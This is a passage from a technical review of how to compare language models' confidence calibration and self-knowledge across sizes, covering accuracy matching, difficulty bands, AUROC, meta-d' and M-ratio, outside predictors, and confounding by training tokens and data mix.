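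In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled for question difficulty to check that a new confidence score did more than recognise hard questions. They tested four models on nine benchmarks, using the other three models to measure difficulty for each. For ordinary stated confidence, the control barely changed the average AUROC on MMLU-Pro, from 0.815 to 0.817. On OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems in maths and physics, the average fell from 0.845 to 0.746, so much of the original AUROC there came from telling hard problems from easy ones.

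A comparison between model sizes should use the same outside models to rate difficulty for both sizes, so that "equally difficult" means the same thing for each. It should also give each difficulty band the same weight for both sizes. Zhang and colleagues weighted each band by its number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which is reasonable for a single model. But a small model has many of its pairs in the easy bands and a large model has many in the hard bands, so these weights would tilt the two models' averages toward different questions.

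The bands hold difficulty only roughly fixed, and they don't equalise accuracy. In the example, the models can be compared only in the hard band, because the large model makes no mistakes on easy questions. In the hard band, the small model's AUROC is 0.74 and the large model's is 0.70, but their accuracies are 20% and 70%.

Narrowing the bands holds difficulty more nearly constant, but soon leaves too few mistakes to compare. Zhang and colleagues' own score stayed above chance in 35 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a programming test that left few pairs to compare, because the model had 89% accuracy and few problems were of intermediate difficulty.

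The narrowest possible band is a single question answered many times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* uses a within-question AUROC, so it has to exclude every question whose answers were all right or all wrong. A large model that answers most questions consistently would have few questions left.

### Checkpoints with equal accuracy

A researcher with access to a large model's training checkpoints can find one that is as accurate as the finished small model. The researcher can then compare the two on the full set of questions, without selecting questions by whether the models answered them correctly.

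The eight Pythia models are suitable for comparing sizes at equal accuracy. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined calibration across all eight sizes, but followed it through training only for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so it didn't make this comparison.

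Matching the models on accuracy here leaves them unequal in training, because the large model's early checkpoint was trained on less text. Training length can affect confidence by itself. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that image classifiers with longer pretraining made fewer mistakes but had slightly higher calibration error.

An early checkpoint also misses the final stage of training, when developers usually make the updates smaller. The 2021 study avoided this problem by training a separate model to completion for each training length, but most researchers working on large language models can't afford to do this.

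Two models with the same overall accuracy may get different questions right, so researchers should check how much their mistakes overlap. They should also compare the models at several accuracy levels, because a single pair of checkpoints may be unusual.

### Do larger models do worse at equal accuracy?

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) concluded in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that larger models tend to be worse calibrated when accuracy is held fixed. They compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) on the science, maths, engineering and health questions of MMLU-Pro.

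The paper took each model's confidences from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. Each probe was trained on 1,000 easy questions, of which every model got over 90% right, because the paper is about what to do when no hard training questions are available. It proposes training the probe on a deliberately weakened copy of the model, which makes more mistakes, and then applying that probe to the original.

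Across all questions, the ordinary probes had better Brier scores on the larger models. The table gives the results for probes that read the model's state after it answered.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.683 |

For the size comparison in Appendix F, Hager and colleagues kept only the questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. This left each model with 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones, an accuracy of 54.3%. The order of the models then reversed. The ordinary probes' Brier score got worse with each increase in size, and it worsened more between 8 and 12 billion parameters than between 12 and 14 billion. The appendix gives these scores only as a graph. Probes trained on weakened models showed no consistent trend.

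That last result suggests the trend comes at least partly from the probes, because the models were the same in both cases and only the probes' training differed. A probe that has seen few mistakes will tend to predict that nearly every answer is right, and a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for the probe to learn from. On ARC-Easy, a similarly easy test, Llama got 7.1% of the questions wrong, Gemma 2.9% and Phi-4 2.1%. At those rates, 1,000 training questions would produce 71, 29 and 21 mistakes. The number of mistakes falls more from Llama to Gemma than from Gemma to Phi-4, and the Brier score also worsens more at that first step. So accuracy may still have affected the comparison through the probes' training data, even though the test questions were matched.

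The matching also removed a larger share of Llama's mistakes than of Phi-4's. Llama got 36.6% of all the questions right, and 780 of its right answers were shared, so there must have been at least about 2,130 questions. Llama therefore made at least 1,350 mistakes, and the matching kept fewer than half of them. It kept about twice as large a share of Phi-4's mistakes. The Llama mistakes it removed were on questions that at least one larger model could answer. If Llama's probe was more confident about those than about the hardest questions, as with the small model in the example, the matching made Llama look better calibrated than it was.

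Selection among the right answers could have biased the comparison in the opposite direction, because it removed at least 46% of Phi-4's right answers, probably the harder ones, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear. Hager and colleagues warn that their method probably limits the comparison to the most extreme questions.

Each model also comes from a different family. Even if size had no effect, three scores would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three models, but their conclusion is too strong for this evidence.

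Yang and colleagues provide a better test because they compare sizes within a family and use the models' own confidence signals: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among samples. With two pairs of models, three scores and five tests, their tables contain 30 size comparisons for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. This is how often the larger model had the better Brier score:

| Test | All questions | Same outcome | Reweighted |
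|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The other four tests | 17 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 7 of 24 (2 ties) |

The larger models' clear advantage on the full question sets disappears when models are compared at equal accuracy. In these comparisons, the larger model usually did better on MMLU-Pro, the test that Hager and colleagues used, but usually did worse on the other four tests, which cover trivia, current facts, graduate-level science and reasoning puzzles. Two of those four tests have only about 200 questions each, and the 30 comparisons are far from independent because they all involve the same four models.

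(Yang and colleagues also include a third pair, GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The "matched" scores in those rows are identical to scores from another comparison, in which they matched each model with itself at a lower reasoning effort. The two sizes were therefore not matched with each other, and the counts above leave them out.)

Across all 720 comparisons, including those between reasoning settings, matching on accuracy reversed the original ranking 265 times. When the researchers redrew the questions at random, 122 of these reversals appeared in at least 95% of the draws. Many of the reversals could therefore be noise, and a study that reports one should include a confidence interval.

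### The objection that accuracy is a mediator

Holding a mediator such as accuracy fixed removes part of the effect under study, which is a standard objection to the practice in causal analysis. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the models' stated confidence barely changed with size, so matching them on accuracy would remove nearly all of the improvement in ECE.

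If larger models judge their answers better because they know more, a comparison restricted to what both models know will miss some of that improvement. For example, a model that knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can also recognise that "Sydney" is a wrong answer.

Matching can also create an association where none existed. Suppose there are four models, one for each combination of small or large size and ordinary or good training data. Better data raises the AUROC, but size doesn't affect it.

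| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary data | 50% | 0.70 |
| Small, good data | 60% | 0.80 |
| Large, ordinary data | 60% | 0.70 |
| Large, good data | 70% | 0.80 |

The average AUROC is 0.75 at both sizes. But of the two models with 60% accuracy, the large one has an AUROC 0.10 lower. The small one matched the large one's accuracy because it had better training data, which also made its confidence better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

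The first part of the objection is right about the total effect of size, which the raw scores measure. A study of self-knowledge needs scores compared at equal accuracy to measure any effect of size that remains after accounting for accuracy, but it should report the raw scores too.

Yang and colleagues are inconsistent about this distinction. In an appendix, they treat accuracy as a confounder, by analogy with medical studies that reweight patients by characteristics they had before treatment. In their results, however, they say that some of the gains from reasoning are "mediated by improved answer accuracy". The second description is better, because a model's accuracy is partly a result of its size or its reasoning. For the same reason, the matched score is not a corrected version of the raw one.

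A researcher can meet the second part of the objection only by comparing models from one family with the same training data.

### Choosing a method

The number of mistakes usually limits the choice. By the earlier standard-error formula, an AUROC of 0.80 computed from 100 mistakes and 900 right answers has a standard error of about 0.02 or 0.03. A difficulty band with 50 right and 50 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.05 at an AUROC of 0.75, and averaging four such bands halves that error. The numbers in the table are rules of thumb based on these figures.

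| Question | What the researcher has | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which finished system should an operator use? | Both systems' answers | Raw risk-coverage curves, with no matching |
| Is a gap in AURC, precision-recall area, ECE or Brier score more than a gap in accuracy? | At least 100 mistakes from the more accurate model | Reweighting, at two or more target accuracies |
| Is the larger model's confidence better on equally hard questions? | Several outside models, and 50 right and 50 wrong answers per band from each model | Difficulty bands, with the same weights for both models |
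| The same, with only a few hundred questions or no outside models | Both models' answers to the same questions | Shared outcomes, reported with the share of questions discarded and the confidences on them |
| Can a nearly perfect model detect its mistakes? | A supply of harder questions | Separate question sets with a similar spread of difficulty |
| Does the number of parameters matter by itself? | Checkpoints from one family, trained on the same data | Checkpoints matched at several accuracies |

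If two methods disagree, the researcher should look at each model's confidence in the mistakes that only one method kept. In the example, this would show that the small model is overconfident on easy questions, which is more useful to know than either average.

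## Measures that adjust for accuracy

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers also have to adjust for differences in accuracy, but they usually do so by calculation instead of matching. They estimate how well confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones at a person's level of skill, then measure how close the person comes to that limit. This works only for tasks with two possible answers. For open-ended questions, researchers need another measure, or they can test how much a model's confidence adds to what an outsider could have predicted.

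### An ideal two-choice observer

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of decisions between two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. It assumes that each sentence gives the observer one number as evidence. For each kind of sentence, the numbers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is −d'/2 for negative sentences and +d'/2 for positive ones. The distance between the means, d' ("d prime"), measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds apart. An ideal observer answers "positive" if the number is above zero and "negative" if it is below, and its confidence is the number's distance from zero.

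If both kinds of sentence are equally common, the log-odds that an answer is right equal d' times the distance from zero. Ranking answers by distance therefore ranks them by their chance of being right, and no observer could do better with this evidence.

The observer's accuracy is a = Φ(d'/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To find the AUROC, count evidence as positive when it points to the right answer, and add up the evidence from two random questions. The sum is above zero in two cases: both answers are right, or exactly one is right and it has the higher confidence. The sum has mean d' and variance 2, so

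Φ(d'/√2) = a² + 2a(1 − a) × AUROC

AUROC = [Φ(d'/√2) − a²] / [2a(1 − a)]

| d' | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The AUROC rises by 0.24 although the observer always uses all of its evidence. At d' = 1, much of the evidence lies close to zero, so the observer is often nearly guessing. If three sizes of a language model behaved like this, AUROC would rise steeply with size even though the larger models were no better at using what they know.

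### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau turned this idea into a measure in 2012. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) call it the gold standard in their field. Computing the measure takes four steps.

1. Compute d' from the answers alone. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Then d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ.
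2. For each confidence level, find the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers at or above it.
3. Find the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce those shares. This is meta-d'. In practice, a program looks for the value that makes the observed ratings most likely, allowing for any tendency to favour one of the two answers.
4. Divide. The M-ratio is meta-d' / d'.

The M-ratio measures *metacognitive efficiency*, which is how much of the available information about a system's correctness its confidence reflects, given how well the system does the task. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence is as informative about correctness as an ideal observer's would be at that level of skill, and 0 means that it carries no such information.

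In the following example, a small and a large model differ a great deal in AUROC but have the same M-ratio.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 73.4% | 89.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 26.6% | 10.6% |
| d' | 0.625 + 0.625 = 1.25 | 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.50 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Meta-d' | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| M-ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The meta-d' values come from the previous table, where an ideal observer with an AUROC of 0.66 has a d' of 1 and one with an AUROC of 0.80 has a d' of 2. Ideal observers with the models' actual d' values would reach 0.70 and 0.86, so both models fall somewhat short of what their d' values allow.

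### Three language models on three tasks

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

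| Task | Model | d' | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.874 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.805 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.852 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.726 | 0.87 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.629 | 0.65 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.668 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.772 | 0.83 |
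| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.565 | 0.71 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.546 | 0.69 |

AUROC and M-ratio disagree most when the same model does different tasks. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changes between the sentiment task and the speech-or-writing task, but its AUROC falls from 0.874 to 0.726, which on its own would suggest a large loss of self-knowledge. DeepSeek's AUROC ranges from 0.565 to 0.805 across tasks, again with no significant change in M-ratio. Across all nine rows, AUROC and d' have a rank correlation of 0.9.

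AUROC and M-ratio mostly rank models in the same order on a given task, but the sizes of the gaps between models differ. At spotting a missing "the", GPT-5 leads DeepSeek by 0.21 in AUROC and by 0.12 in M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean class the M-ratio lead as inconclusive for practical purposes because its interval includes differences too small to matter.

They also point out two rows that AUROC and M-ratio rank in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.805 against 0.668) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. They attribute Mistral's lower AUROC to its lower d'.

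That explains only part of the gap in AUROC. The ideal-observer formula converts the two meta-d' values to AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77, a gap of 0.06, but the actual gap is 0.14. The rest probably comes from ties. The models used the whole confidence scale only for sentiment, and Mistral used essentially only two of the five ratings. Tied ratings pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas meta-d' is fitted to the ratings that the model did use. A comparison of model sizes can go wrong in the same way if the small model rates nearly everything 5 and the large one spreads its ratings out.

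These models are finished products from three developers, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of size. It shows that the method is practical for language models, because they can answer thousands of questions without fatigue.

### How well the correction works in people

The M-ratio is supposed to be independent of accuracy, and two large reanalyses of human data tested whether it is. Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. To test the effect of accuracy, he compared easy and hard versions of visual tasks in three datasets with 970 participants. The table gives the average change in each measure, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), from the hardest to the easiest condition, and the change when he recoded the ratings so that participants seemed more confident. A perfect measure would have zeros in both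 columns.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| AUROC divided by its ideal value | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

(Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty come from explicit models of how people form confidence. Higher values of both mean worse metacognition, at least in the original models.)

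Dividing by d' removes most of the dependence on accuracy but slightly overcorrects, so easier tasks give lower M-ratios. Subtracting d' overcorrects much more. Meta-uncertainty looks best in the first column, but it was much noisier than the other measures, and noise makes any effect look smaller. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default, alongside at least one other measure.

In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) used a public collection of 145 datasets with 6,912 participants. He computed d' on one half of each person's answers and the M-ratio on the other half, because a chance error in d' would affect both if they came from the same answers, creating a false correlation. The M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each unit increase in d', and the difference measure fell by 0.17. In his simulations, the M-ratio fell towards zero as accuracy approached chance, unless confidence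 was perfect or random.

If that slope of 0.08 also held for language models, it would account for the disagreement that Servajean and Servajean highlight. DeepSeek's d' on sentiment is 0.95 higher than Mistral's on speech or writing, which would lower its M-ratio by 0.076, and the actual difference is 0.078. Nobody has measured the slope for language models, and Guggenmos notes that part of the slope may reflect a real relationship between skill and metacognition. But a difference of this size between two models with different d' is weak evidence that their metacognitive efficiency differs.

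Small models often perform close to chance, so their d' is near zero, and dividing by it makes the M-ratio unstable. Guggenmos found that even among participants with at least 400 answers and a d' above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Rahnev advises keeping d' above 1, which means an accuracy of at least 69% on a two-choice task.

### Questions of mixed difficulty

Both authors warn that mixing easy and hard questions inflates the M-ratio, and nearly every benchmark for language models mixes them. For example, suppose an ideal observer has a d' of 1 on half of the questions and 4 on the other half, and takes this difference into account in its confidence. Its overall accuracy is 83%, which corresponds to a d' of 1.94. But its AUROC is 0.84, which an observer facing questions of one difficulty would reach only with a d' of 2.4. The M-ratio is therefore about 1.24,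 even though the observer by construction uses exactly the information it has.

If d' doubles on every question, as it might in a larger model, the M-ratio falls to about 1.10, even though the observer is still ideal. The easy questions were already almost certain to be answered correctly, so most of the improvement comes on the hard ones, and the two kinds of question become more alike in accuracy. Someone comparing these two "models" on the same test would conclude that the larger one had lower metacognitive efficiency.

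Computing the M-ratio within difficulty bands, as described earlier for AUROC, reduces this problem.

### Why open-ended questions have no M-ratio

A model that answers "What is the capital of Australia?" isn't choosing between two alternatives, so its answers have no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d'. Some researchers have computed an M-ratio anyway by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and high or low confidence as the response. Cacioli did this before dropping the measure.

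He objects that d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Suppose the confidences of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with equal spread. If their means are 0.5 standard deviations apart, d' and meta-d' are both 0.5. If they are 2 apart, both are 2. The M-ratio is 1 both times, even though confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers far better in the second case. Because d' no longer measures skill at the task, dividing by it does not adjust for accuracy.

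The ratios in his data were not all exactly 1 because real confidences don't have exactly equal spreads. The ratios closely followed the relative spread of the two distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.95. An M-ratio on trivia questions therefore mostly describes the shape of the distributions. The method also doesn't cover multiple-choice tests with four options, because the ideal observer above chooses between only two.

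### Dividing information by entropy

The measure of informativeness that Cacioli used instead goes back to a 2023 proposal by Peter Dayan. It requires only a grade and a confidence for each answer:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The denominator is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence. At accuracy a, it is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits, with a maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The numerator is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty.

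In the earlier example with 100 questions, the small model was right 45% of the time, and was highly confident in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The entropy of whether an answer is right is therefore 0.993 bits. The model was highly confident in 58% of its answers, and 62% of those were right, compared with 21% of the rest. The average entropy within these two groups, weighted by their size, is 0.870 bits. Knowing the model's confidence therefore reduces the entropy by 0.123 bits, and dividing by 0.993 gives 0.12.

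The table repeats the calculation at higher accuracies, first with the same 80% and 40%, then for the ideal two-choice observer.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Entropy | Information | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 80% and 40% | 45% | 0.70 | 0.993 | 0.123 | 0.12 |
| | 85% | 0.70 | 0.610 | 0.067 | 0.11 |
| | 99% | 0.70 | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Ideal observer | 69% | 0.66 | 0.891 | 0.052 | 0.06 |
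| | 84% | 0.80 | 0.631 | 0.117 | 0.19 |
| | 93% | 0.90 | 0.354 | 0.114 | 0.32 |

Dividing by entropy does not remove the dependence on accuracy. In the upper half, the division corrects for most of the change in the share of right answers, but the measure still falls at very high accuracy while AUROC stays constant. In the lower half, the measure rises more than fivefold even though the observer uses all the information it has at every level of accuracy. Entropy is the total uncertainty about correctness, and even an ideal observer can remove only part of it. A measure of metacognitive efficiency would have to divide by the removable part, and nobody knows how large that is for open-ended questions.

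In Cacioli's data, normalised information ranked his four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions. He also reports that it perfectly predicted which models gained the most accuracy from withholding the less confident half of their answers. The base version of Llama 3 gained 26.3 percentage points, its instruction-tuned version 24.4 and Gemma 2 17.4. But less accurate models have more to gain. If their confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, these three models would have gained 47.8, 41.6 and 37.3 points. The instruction-tuned Llama achieved the largest share of its maximum gain (59%, against 55% for the base version and 47% for Gemma), so the perfect prediction also partly reflects accuracy.

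### What an outsider could have predicted

A researcher can compare a model with an outsider who never sees its confidence, instead of with an ideal observer. A question about an obscure river is hard for nearly every model. If a model is less confident on such questions, its confidence will predict its mistakes, but an outsider who knows which rivers are obscure could predict them too. Predicting mistakes in this way is therefore not enough for *self-access* as philosophers use the term. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with self-access should judge its own state better than another model given the same outside information.

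To apply the control, researchers first predict the model's correctness from outside information alone, such as how many other models solved the question or how confident another model is. They then add the model's own confidence to the predictor and count only the improvement in prediction as self-knowledge, measured on questions not used to fit the predictor.

The same example with 100 questions shows how much this can change. Suppose that an outsider knows only which 50 questions are easy.

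| Answers ranked by | AUROC, small model | AUROC, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Easy or hard | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Difficulty, then own confidence | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The label "easy" predicts each model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence does. Adding the confidence to the label still raises AUROC by 0.06 for the small model and 0.08 for the large one. Differences in AUROC can still depend on accuracy, and the 0.02 gap between these two gains would mean little.

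How famous a subject is can play the same role as difficulty. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, found that models typically rated their confidence 5 when the person or thing in the question was famous and 3 when it was obscure. Among the answers with low certainty, knowing the particular fact still went with higher confidence, but it explained only about 2% of the variation.

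### Tests with other models as predictors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They used about 10,000 graded responses for training and about 3,500 for testing. When the predictor saw the response, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, because Qwen answers more of the questions correctly (83.5% against Llama's 78.3%) and can check Llama's work.

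To remove that advantage, they hid the response and asked only whether the model would get the question right. Llama's predictions about itself were then 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%. They concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

These two figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so a predictor that always answered "right" would be about as accurate as either model. Two predictors can tie at that level because neither uses any useful signal, or because accuracy is too crude to reflect the signal they do use, so AUROC would be a better test.

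They do report AUROCs for another experiment, in which Qwen3-8B learned from the graded responses of eight models and then judged responses it could see.

| Model under test | Own P(True) | Qwen3-8B, trained on this model | Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The eight models did not include Qwen3-32B. A separate model with 8 billion parameters predicts each model's mistakes at least as well as the model's own P(True), which gives operators a good reason to train one. But the comparison is an unfair test of self-knowledge, because the separate model was trained on thousands of graded examples and P(True) used none. The general version of the separate model was also trained on about eight times as many examples as each specific version.

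In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. For each model, one probe used that model's own internal state after it had processed the question, and others used the states of the other two models or of a separate text-embedding model. All the probes were given the same training.

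On the full tests, a model's own state had no consistent advantage over another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will be right can also predict fairly well whether Llama will be. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes using a model's own state did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. They still had no advantage in maths.

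This result is better evidence for some self-knowledge about facts, but it overstates how much that knowledge would help on an ordinary test. On the questions where the models disagree, any sign in Gemma's state that Gemma will be right is a sign that Llama will be wrong, so the outside probe's best clue leads to wrong predictions. The maths result is more convincing because the outside probes kept up despite this handicap. A check with Qwen3-32B gave the same overall pattern, so nothing yet indicates that the advantage grows with size.

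The outsider's information matters as much as its ability. Zhang and colleagues built a confidence score from a model's record on similar past tasks, and it beat the model's stated confidence by 0.08 in AUROC. The lead was still 0.05 after controlling for difficulty for other models. They attribute this to the record showing which questions are hard for that particular model. But anyone can read such a record, so the knowledge it provides about the model need not be self-knowledge.

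Experiments on predicting behaviour instead of correctness have given mixed results on whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour generally did so better than another model could, with GPT-3.5 as an exception. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read their own measured history and predicted how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same histories.

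A weak outsider biases a size comparison towards the larger model. If every outsider knows less than the large model, part of the large model's knowledge of the subject will count as knowledge of itself. Researchers should therefore include at least one outsider from another family that is about as accurate as the large model, use the same outsiders for both sizes, and train every predictor on the same number of graded answers. Hiding the answers during the test also helps, because an outsider can't check an answer it can't see.

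## Separating parameter count from training tokens and data mix

Adjusting for accuracy doesn't show why a larger model judges its answers better. The cause may be more parameters, more training tokens or a better data mix, and developers usually change several of these together. To tell these causes apart, researchers need models whose parameter count, training tokens and data mix vary independently.

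### When tokens rise with size

Suppose AUROC depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D in this way:

AUROC = b₀ + b₁ log N + b₂ log D

The researcher wants b₁, the effect of size when the amount of text stays the same. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. If a developer follows this rule at every size, log D equals log N + log 20, and the equation becomes

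AUROC = (b₀ + b₂ log 20) + (b₁ + b₂) log N

A regression can then estimate only the sum b₁ + b₂. If AUROC rises by 0.04 with each doubling of size, size may account for all of the increase or none of it. Size could even have a negative effect that is smaller than the positive effect of the extra text. Testing more sizes or more questions makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate b₁ from b₂.

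The problem remains when the ratio varies a little. Google trained its Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens, respectively. The correlation between log N and log D is 0.98, which makes the standard error of b₁ about five times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Four models are also very few for estimating three coefficients.

### An example with four models

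The AUROCs in this table are invented.

| | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.74 |

If the developer trains the larger model on more text, the public sees only the 0.62 and the 0.74. Size accounts for 0.04 of the 0.12 difference and the extra text for 0.08, but the whole difference seems to come from size.

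Someone who compares a new small model with an older large one may see the other two values, 0.70 and 0.66. The larger model then looks worse by 0.04, although size helps at both amounts of training text.

Size rises sevenfold in this table and text tenfold. Per doubling, size adds 0.014 and text adds 0.024.

The two effects may also depend on each other. If the large model reached 0.78 with 1 trillion tokens, size would add 0.04 at the smaller token count and 0.08 at the larger. A study should then report both values, because size would have no single effect.

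The 0.04 still includes any effect of higher accuracy, so the researcher also has to compare the models at equal accuracy.

### Differences in recipe within a family

A common remedy is to compare only models from one family. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, researchers who predict a large model's performance from smaller ones usually require the models to share an architecture and a training distribution, and to differ only in parameter count and training size. Many released families don't meet this standard. The table gives figures published by their developers.

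| Family | Training tokens | Other differences between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 1 trillion for 7B and 13B, 1.4 trillion for 33B and 65B | Lower learning rate for the two larger models |
| Llama 3.2 (2024), text models | Up to 9 trillion for 1B and 3B | Meta pruned both from Llama 3.1 8B and distilled them from the 8B and 70B models |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 2 trillion for 1B, 4 trillion for 4B, 12 trillion for 12B, 14 trillion for 27B | Distillation at every size; the 1B model can't read images |
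| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion for the series | Distillation in post-training up to 14B; reinforcement learning for 32B |
| Delphi (2026) | 1.2 billion for 0.4B, 160 billion for 9.7B, 600 billion for 25B | Tokens rise with size by design |

(Pruning removes parts of a finished model to make a smaller one. Distillation trains a model to imitate a larger one's output.)

Two pairs of Llama 1 models, 7B with 13B and 33B with 65B, isolate the effect of size fairly well because the models in each pair were trained on the same amount of text. Comparing 7B with 65B confounds a tenfold increase in size with a 40% increase in training text.

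Llama 3.2 1B began as part of Llama 3.1 8B, so its scores, including in comparisons with the 8B model, don't show what a 1-billion-parameter model would learn from scratch.

The Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues compared differed in post-training. Alibaba distilled the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from larger ones, but used reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model. Most of the rise in AUROC came among the distilled models, so this difference can't explain it. Accuracy could, since it also rose steeply over the same range.

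### Suites built for comparison

Some research groups have trained sets of models specifically so that others can study what size and data do.

| Suite | Same at every size | What varies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Text, its order, and about 300 billion tokens | Size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters; several seeds up to 410 million | No finished runs on less text |
| DataDecide | About 100 tokens per parameter | Size, up to about 1 billion parameters; 25 data mixes; three seeds | Tokens rise with size |
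| Delphi | Data mix and training recipe | Size and tokens, partly independently; several seeds at some sizes | One data mix in the main suite |

(A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.)

Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI, lets researchers compare model sizes at a fixed amount of training text. But the smaller models are trained more thoroughly relative to their size. Each model sees 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 25 for the largest. EleutherAI also trained versions on text with duplicates removed, so Pythia allows one comparison of training data as well.

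DataDecide, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is better for studying the effect of the data mix. A researcher can compare several mixes at one model size, or check whether a size trend is the same in each mix. But a researcher can't use it to separate the effect of size from that of token count, because Ai2 trained larger models on proportionally more text.

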